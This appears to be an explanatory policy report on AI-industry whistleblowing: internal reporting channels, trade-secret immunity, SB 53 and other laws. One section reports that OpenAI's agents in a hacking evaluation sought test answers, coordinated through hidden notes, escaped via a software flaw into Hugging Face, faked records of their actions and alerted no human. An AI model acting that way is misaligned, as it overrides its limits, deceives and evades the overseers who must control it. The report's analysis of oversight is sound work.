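An employee needs much less evidence to make a report than the company or an authority needs to reach a finding. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects reports made in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention. It excludes concerns that the reporter knows to be false or misleading. Whistleblower statutes set their own tests, but they usually require a reasonable belief.

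In the Heron example, an engineer who had seen the test log and used the model on 9 March would have good grounds for a report. The engineer's belief would still have been reasonable if an earlier test run turned up later, but not if the engineer had known about that run and left it out.

A careful report separates what the engineer saw, what colleagues said and what the engineer infers from both. For example, the engineer can attest to having used Heron on 9 March, when the test log showed 31 of 100 tests complete. If the report instead concludes that the company skipped its safety tests, the company can rebut that claim by pointing to the tests it did run.

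### Keeping and handing over documents

An employee who has seen a damning record will want a copy, in case the company alters it or denies that it exists. Copying it is often the riskiest step. Test results, security designs and computing allocations may be trade secrets, and under American law stealing them can carry up to ten years in prison. To be guilty, a person must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. That doesn't describe most whistleblowers, but a company can also sue them.

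Since 2016, federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) has granted immunity from federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

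Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary (punitive) damages or legal fees from an employee who received no notice.

The immunity has four limits that matter at an AI company:

- **There must be a suspected violation of law.** A broken voluntary promise may not qualify by itself. The employee would need to suspect something more, such as a breach of California's AI safety law.
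- **Only officials and lawyers count as recipients.** The section gives no immunity for telling a journalist or a third-party evaluator, or for posting the secret online.
- **It does not excuse unlawful access.** An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to read the safety committee's minutes can still be liable for doing so, even if the minutes go straight to a regulator.
- **It applies to liability under trade-secret law.** It does not itself stop the company from dismissing the employee or suing for breach of contract.

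The last limit is that taking documents can be grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and allows them to go to outside authorities without telling the company first. But its examples of misconduct include "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law" and the exfiltration of internal information. An employee could therefore make a protected report and still face dismissal for the download that supported it. The two sides would then argue about whether the download was the real reason and whether the law protected it, which the employee may not have known when copying the file.

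Companies have a fair argument for strict rules. A security team that sees someone copy hundreds of files at night cannot tell whether the files are going to a regulator or a competitor. OpenAI monitors its staff for anomalous activity, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights as bait for intruders. An employee who looks for evidence outside their normal work may set off the same alarms as a spy. Whether an employee mishandled information can also be disputed afterwards. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and said they had mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak.

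Employees can remain bound by confidentiality obligations after they resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the company's exit agreement but was still bound by the obligations he had accepted when he joined, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

Employees can often report a record without copying it. If they give its title, date and location, and name the people who have seen it, an authority with the necessary powers will know exactly what to demand from the company. It is best to speak to a lawyer before copying anything, and to ask where to keep personal notes, which can also contain confidential information.

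### Testimony without documents

Researchers who study how countries could verify agreements on AI face a similar problem. A government would want to know whether another country's developers were following the rules, but no developer would let foreign inspectors copy its models or code. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to verify compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

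Under one proposed scheme, employees check a developer's claims about its work, so they don't need to recognise a violation themselves. The developer first declares what it has done, for example which code it used to train a model and how it divided its computing power. Employees then privately check the parts of the declaration that relate to their own work, using a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. An engineer whose project used far more chips than the developer declared can say so without removing a file. The two sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose, which would typically include a general description of the violation and leads for investigators, but not digital copies of models, data or code.

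To protect witnesses, the scheme would also have all the relevant employees visit the inspectors' office regularly and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because a determined violator could confine the secret to a few loyal people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another survey of the options, is more optimistic about the practicalities and rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. That rating concerns how soon governments could set them up and doesn't measure how many violations they would catch.

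There is some reason to expect insiders to talk. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on the idea that people working on a secret training run may fear the result. They could report prohibited research or AI chips diverted from monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that companies are less likely to mislead anyone if their staff believe they can safely tell the government. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper tests its argument on AI companies.

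A domestic regulator could use the central idea without a treaty. It could show evaluation engineers the company's published account of its tests and ask each of them whether it accurately describes the part they worked on. In the Heron example, the regulator would learn the test log's dates without anyone copying the log.

### Automation may leave fewer witnesses

Employees hold this evidence because they do the work, and AI systems are taking over more of that work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI was generating half of the new code at Google by early 2026. The researchers warn that automation could lead companies to employ far fewer researchers and leave decisions about dangerous models to a handful of people. Those who remain might also no longer know the systems well enough to spot errors.

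Baker and colleagues expect some people to stay involved, including executives, data centre workers and staff who oversee the models in use. But these people would be worse witnesses to whether a company kept most of its safety commitments. A data centre technician can't tell whether a test was complete, and the executives who can find out may have decided to skip it.

Even an employee who approved a piece of work may know little about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that the volume of such work could overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to follow. Someone who approved a thousand changes in a week could truthfully testify that they approved them, but not to what the changes did.

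Automation could also improve the evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. They also note that companies can monitor AI systems continuously in ways that people would not accept. If an AI agent skips a test, there may be a precise record of when and why. But the company controls that record, so an outsider would still need a right to inspect it or an employee who knew it existed.

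Baker and colleagues briefly consider requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could themselves report the company. A more immediate step would be to track how many people are left who could witness a violation. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how many researchers they employ, how they distribute computing power and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions. If the number of researchers fell steeply, a regulator would know that it could rely less on employees to notice a broken promise.

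## Reporting inside the company

An employee who suspects that an AI company has broken a safety commitment can report it to the company, which handles the report under its own procedure. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was the only large AI company whose full whistleblowing policy was public, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, so its procedure is the easiest to examine step by step.

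### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Its current Raising Concerns Policy, announced on 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union, along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders.

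Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, and that its investigators send any questions back through the line. That protects the caller's name, but the content of a report can still help identify them, for example if only a dozen people knew that a test never ran.

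Suppose the engineer in the Heron example worked at OpenAI, and the company treated the report as misconduct. The report would then go through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
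3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then settles the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. The engineer receives an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and hears from OpenAI again when it has resolved the matter.
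6. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may get back in touch 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether the engineer has suffered for reporting.

This procedure is sensible on paper. Its weakest point is the fourth step, because OpenAI doesn't say who the appropriate manager is when a report concerns a decision by senior management. A vague report may also stop at the second step, which is another reason to include each record's title, date and location.

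### Misconduct or "AI safety concern"

The engineer's report would probably not go through any of those steps. OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes violations of AI safety law and "intentional violations" of OpenAI's own AI safety policies. OpenAI's first example of an AI safety concern is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Other examples include unsafe model outputs, gaps in launch processes and weak monitoring.

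At OpenAI, Compliance reviews an AI safety concern with experts on the subject to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people took part in it. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the process is not "a formal investigation in nature".

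OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for acknowledging an AI safety concern or for giving an update. The company promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over. It doesn't commit to interviewing witnesses or to deciding whether it broke its framework.

The distinction also depends on what the person responsible knew, which the reporter usually can't tell. If the vice-president in the Heron example knew that the tests were unfinished when signing the approval, the approval was an intentional violation and calls for an investigation. If the vice-president trusted a mistaken summary, it was an AI safety concern. The engineer can't tell which, and finding out is one purpose of an investigation. OpenAI encourages people to report when they are unsure whether something is misconduct, but it has no stated rule for cases that could fall into either category.

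OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not sending many safety concerns to investigators. It calls resolving them "a high context endeavor" and expects people to disagree in good faith. An HR investigator has little to add to a dispute over whether a filter is strong enough. Staff might also argue less openly if every such dispute put a colleague under investigation. But an investigator can settle a factual question, such as whether a test was complete on 9 March, with a log and a few interviews. OpenAI could fix most of the problem by moving noncompliance with the framework to the misconduct list.

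Until it does, an engineer who reasonably suspects a breach of California's law can partly avoid the problem by saying so in the report, because a violation of AI safety law counts as misconduct whether or not anyone intended it. This helps less with promises in the Preparedness Framework that go beyond what the law requires.

### The gaps that outside reviewers found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy with legal and governance scholars and sent the company 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the new policy, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three changes were a central role for the Compliance team, where Legal had previously been heavily involved; a separate category for AI safety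 concerns; and deadlines for replying to reporters. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

That score is generous for safety commitments. AIWI welcomed the new category and the new deadlines, but the deadlines apply to misconduct, and OpenAI put noncompliance with its framework in the new category instead. A person who reports a broken commitment may therefore not benefit from the deadlines.

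AIWI also found gaps. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. Someone who reports a concern and disagrees with the outcome has no way to appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has published nothing on how it monitors the system, such as performance indicators or regular reports to the board, so neither staff nor outsiders can judge whether reports lead to action.

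The promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. Most American technology companies employ people "at will", which generally lets them dismiss someone without giving a reason. A promise in a company policy doesn't automatically override that. AIWI found no binding language that would make OpenAI's promise enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and no warning to staff that the promise might be voluntary.

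AIWI judged the written policy, and OpenAI may do more in practice. But an employee deciding whether to call the hotline has little information beyond that policy and the experience of colleagues.

Companies' internal reporting channels can be compared with the requirements of two laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel through which certain staff can report certain dangers. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employers in many industries. It gives them seven days to acknowledge a report and three months after that to tell the whistleblower what they have done or plan to do about it.

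| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Company must offer a channel | Each country decides |
| Acknowledgement | Aim of 2 business days | No deadline | No deadline | 7 days |
| News for the reporter | Within 30 days, then at the end | At the end | Every month | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement |
| News for the board | Audit Committee, if serious | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Every quarter, to officers and directors | No rule |

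According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy does not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. It also omits two other things SB 53 requires, a yearly notice to staff about their rights and a separate path for reports about senior leaders. But AIWI commended OpenAI for letting all its staff use the anonymous channel.

Quarterly reporting may be the most valuable of these duties. Suppose three engineers on different teams each report in the same spring that a monitor is off, and Compliance closes each case because it considers the matter a business decision. No single case would reach the directors, but they would see all three in a quarterly report.

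A company that misses the EU's deadline for acting on a report may lose its protection against public disclosure. As OpenAI explains in its EU appendix, the law may protect someone who goes to the press if the company or an authority took no appropriate action in time.

### What the other companies have published

Anthropic has a channel for reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised to investigate possible noncompliance and to provide a route to the board for reports about the officer's conduct. This channel suits reports of broken commitments better than OpenAI's review does, because noncompliance alone is enough to start an investigation.

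But the channel is narrow. AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company had made public. As of January 2026, Anthropic had promised to publish its full whistleblowing policy but had not yet done so. A channel for reporting noncompliance is also only as useful as the commitments it covers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, which left staff with one fewer firm commitment whose violation they could report.

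Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by 27 January 2026, when AIWI completed its assessment. They may have published one since, or they may have good reporting channels that they keep private. SB 53 requires any company large enough to be covered by the law to have a channel. But job applicants, regulators and researchers need to be able to read a policy to assess it.

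The companies have disclosed slightly more about whether their contracts allow staff to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, scored them on whether they had made clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta and xAI 0.

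AI companies have objected to whistleblower laws mainly because the laws could expose trade secrets, and The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against them on those grounds. This is a serious concern about what employees may disclose, but a poor reason to withhold the procedure for making a report, which contains no technical secrets. Some companies supported AIWI's campaign asking them to publish their whistleblowing policies, but one, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

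### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *The New York Times* first reported the warnings on 29 September. A month later, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas raised the warnings in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers relied on the newspaper's report, so their letter is not independent confirmation.

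The breach itself is much better documented. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off. The models were running as agents, and some of them looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a software package that OpenAI used internally. The main events were:

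- **May:** Agents left one another notes in a shared file repository. On 26 May, some got past the barrier between OpenAI's systems and the internet for the first time.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed, and again the evaluations continued.
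- **9 July:** Agents entered Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 and 21 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and five days later OpenAI took responsibility, as Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) recounts.

Casar (2026), citing the published investigations, wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records of what they had done, and none alerted a human.

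Well before the newspaper's story, Casar and other members of Congress, 29 in all, had asked OpenAI in a letter of 10 August whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident (Rep. Casar's office, 2026, question 6). They also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. It referred Casar to its conference presentation and blog post, and to technical reports from Hugging Face and from JFrog, which makes Artifactory. It also cited the findings of outside investigators, whom it had given six days of supervised access. Casar called the reply insufficient and wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied the disconnected monitoring in any document. According to the October letter, the reply also didn't mention the two employees' warnings. Whoever drafted it may not have known about a conversation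 between two employees and some executives, so the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the warnings. But if the warnings never reached the drafter, that would still be a failure of internal reporting.

OpenAI's public account of the breach largely supports what the employees reportedly said about monitoring. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards it uses in its released products would have detected the incident. It has since promised closer monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning, and a more centralised response to incidents. Constantin reports that on the day of the October letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch in a replay, when the designers know what happened, but 30 hours would have been ample time to shut down a test.

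### What a working channel would have done with the warning

It isn't clear whether the two employees used the Integrity Line. OpenAI advises staff that AI safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions, and talking to executives fits that advice, but a conversation may leave no record. If the executives had passed the warning to Compliance, there would have been a dated record on file, and OpenAI could have checked it to answer Casar's question.

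The next step would have been to classify the warning. Weak monitoring is one of OpenAI's listed AI safety concerns, so under the January policy the warning would have led to a review of whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives presumably had the authority to decide, and the two employees had just informed them. Compliance could have closed the case in good faith without anyone checking which tests had monitoring.

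A better channel would have started with that check. An infrastructure engineer could probably have listed the unmonitored test runs within a day or two. The reviewer would then have asked whether any commitment required monitoring. In February OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A complaint about newer, more capable models would have been a good reason to revisit that judgement.

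The executives who answered the employees were concerned about the release schedule, so the decision about what to do should have gone to people who weren't responsible for that schedule, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. They could have paused the tests, continued them with monitoring, or accepted the risk in writing. Some tests do require engineers to turn safeguards off, because engineers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But a written decision would have given them something to reconsider when the first alert came on 27 June.

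After that, the two employees should have received an answer with reasons and a chance to appeal, neither of which OpenAI's policy guaranteed. There was probably time for both, since the employees spoke up months before the breach.

Even a good reporting channel might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's security systems raised two alerts, and the evaluations continued after both. The on-call staff might have taken the first alert more seriously if they had known about the earlier warning, but they might have made the same decision.

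AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of the employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

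OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. One source said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The sources are anonymous and may not know everything the board did in response. If their accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders heard the concerns years before they made security a priority, and a better hotline would not have made them act sooner.

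### The argument over reporting inside first

Speed is a good reason to tell the company first. A manager can have someone restart a monitor the same afternoon, while a government authority would first have to learn what the monitor does. Colleagues can also supply missing context. In the Heron example, the head of evaluations might have cleared the matter up in five minutes.

An internal report also keeps dangerous details from spreading. OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in software that other companies use too, and describing the flaw publicly before it was fixed would have helped attackers. OpenAI says it bans revealing trade secrets partly because its technology is important to national security. The threat is real. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

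But the need for secrecy is mainly a reason not to go public. Reporting to a government authority that can keep a secret doesn't carry the same risk, so only speed and context clearly favour reporting to the company instead.

Critics of internal reporting first object that the people who receive reports work for the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by a company's legal department. AIWI quotes the Center's warning that company lawyers don't have to pass a complaint on to the government and must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". A lawyer who hears about a broken commitment may first work out how to defend the company.

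At OpenAI, Compliance runs the hotline and coordinates the reviews, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Legal is still one of the teams that handle potential violations. OpenAI also has not ruled out invoking attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. An employee who later sued for retaliation might then be unable to see what managers and lawyers had written about the report.

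Reporting only inside the company can leave a person with less legal protection. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who never reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An internal report also gives a dishonest manager time to hide evidence, though the employee can reduce that risk by seeing a lawyer first.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends largely on what the company's leaders already know. AIWI suggests that employees ask how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem, whether fixing it would suit the company's commercial interests, and how the company has treated people who spoke up before. If a filter has been off by accident and nobody has noticed, the company will probably want to know, and an internal report is the quickest way to get the filter back on. In the case of the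 two OpenAI employees, the executives already knew about the problem and had a commercial reason to leave it alone, so telling them again would probably have achieved little.

For serious concerns, AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before taking the matter further. Its Third Opinion service also lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. OpenAI's policy also allows reports to an authority, so someone who wants a quick fix but doubts that the company will provide one can report to the company and the authority on the same day.

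## Reporting to government and what the law protects

An employee who reports a concern to the government needs a law that forbids the company from punishing them for it. Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a test it had promised in a blog post may therefore have no protection, even if the report is accurate.

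Lawmakers can address this problem in three ways. They can require a company to follow its published safety framework, which makes violating the framework illegal. They can protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone broke a law. Or they can treat a false safety claim as deceiving investors or consumers, which is often already illegal. California relies mainly on the first approach and New York on the second, while federal law offers AI employees little except the third.

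### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but if it fails to follow its framework, it breaks California law and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

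The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties. Outsiders can have trouble telling who is covered, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only large developer publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic has published a framework to satisfy the law, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it too.

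Whether a promise is legally binding may depend on which document it is in. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations and kept stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework. An employee could argue that both are binding, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has identified the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that one. The wording of the law doesn't settle whether both are binding.

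A company can break the law by lying about a voluntary promise, even if breaking the promise itself is legal. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including statements about measures outside the safety framework the law requires. If a company skipped a bioweapons test that it had promised only in a blog post, it might have broken no law, but it probably would by announcing that it had run the test. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company might not be in breach if its spokesperson relied on a mistaken briefing.

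### Who can report what in California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large AI developer to ignore its safety framework, any employee of the developer can report that violation under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI considers this SB 53's major success. An employee can also tell the attorney general that a company's published account of its safety work is false.

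Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is less sure that ordinary employees benefit, and finds it unclear what SB 53 means for people who don't meet its definition of a covered employee. The Institute's reading is better on this point, because SB 53 expressly preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of the act under section 1102.5.

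Only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

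The Institute points out that this definition could cover many employees or only a few. Anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a court might treat a large part of the staff as covered. Another court might include only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer has to decide whether to report before knowing how a court would read the definition.

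The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

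- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face hack would meet the last of these conditions, but an employee who had foreseen it would also have needed grounds to expect harm on this scale. A model that helps a human criminal carry out a cyberattack doesn't qualify, however much damage the attack does. The Institute adds that if a model threatened hundreds of lives in separate accidents, each might be too small to count as a "single incident".

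The Institute considers the "reasonable cause" standard friendly to whistleblowers, but it worries that the threshold will make employees reluctant to speak. Few engineers could say whether a new kind of failure would injure 20 people or 200.

### Where a Californian report goes

Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to the press, even when danger is imminent. Luskin and the Institute doubt that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this should make little difference because the federal attorney general is a federal authority.

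SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The law that created the hotline requires the state to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Institute is therefore partly wrong to criticise SB 53 for not requiring the state to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The caller has less assurance after the initial review. The attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. Members of the public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

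The attorney general has grounds to sue if an employee reports that a company has broken its framework, but may have none if the reported danger breaks no law. The Institute finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to step in when no law is broken, and doubts that the state has enough expertise to judge such reports. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This should give the first public indication of whether anyone uses the law.

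Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order against the company, such as one restoring their job. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the company.

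Luskin objects that the law does not spell out back pay or damages, though employees can combine its remedies with those in other California laws. She suggests that an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal may be easier to win, since it does not depend on SB 53's definitions. An employee's lawsuit is a greater threat to a company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. The Institute thinks this fine is far too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

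SB 53 also makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so someone working on a defence project should have a lawyer check what protection remains.

### What lawmakers removed from SB 53

The bill once protected contractors. Lawmakers took them out, along with several other provisions, before the final votes in September 2025. According to the Assembly committee, they made the changes to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. They also:

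- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030;
- limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. "Illusion" is fair for contractors, who lost their protection entirely, but too strong for employees. Any employee can now report a company that breaks its framework, and no earlier law written for AI allowed this.

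There is a case for limiting reports of danger to specialists, but it is a weak reason to exclude contractors. The Institute accepts that the people who manage these risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. But AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, and a contractor who spends months trying to make a model give bioweapons advice may understand the danger better than most of the permanent staff.

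### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and the Institute notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors. Whistleblowers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. One exception is when they reasonably believe that telling the employer would lead it to destroy evidence.

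That helps staff at an AI company's New York office, but probably not an engineer in San Francisco. New York also has its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes duties similar to those in SB 53.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, quote an Illinois law that also protects employees who report what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They cite a federal law under which railway workers can report a hazardous safety condition without identifying a broken rule. California could have used either law as a model for AI.

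Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU whistleblower directive (Directive 2019/1937) to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and the staff of subcontractors. It also forbids retaliation against the whistleblower's relatives and colleagues. SB 53 has no such rule, and the Institute considers this a serious gap in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

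The directive covers breaches of EU rules and conduct that defeats their purpose, but not every broken promise. Broken promises about safety tests will often be linked to those rules, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A promise to give a safety team a fifth of the company's chips would be harder to connect to any duty in the act.

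The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had an online tool for whistleblowers since November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and whistleblowers can use it to answer questions and receive updates. They do not have to report to the company first.

An engineer in California could use the tool as well, and the report might lead the AI Office to investigate, but the directive probably would not protect the engineer's job. Member states put its protection into effect through their own employment laws, which are of little use against an American employer that dismisses someone in America.

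### The federal gap and *Digital Realty*

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, but only by government employees. Private employees must rely on separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned a government body about the Hugging Face hack in advance.

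Securities fraud law can help if the company misled investors, and it applies to private companies too when they sell shares. If an AI company told investors that it completes every safety test before release, an engineer who knew that it routinely didn't could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids the company to retaliate against someone who reports a suspected securities violation to the SEC. The SEC also pays rewards for some reports.

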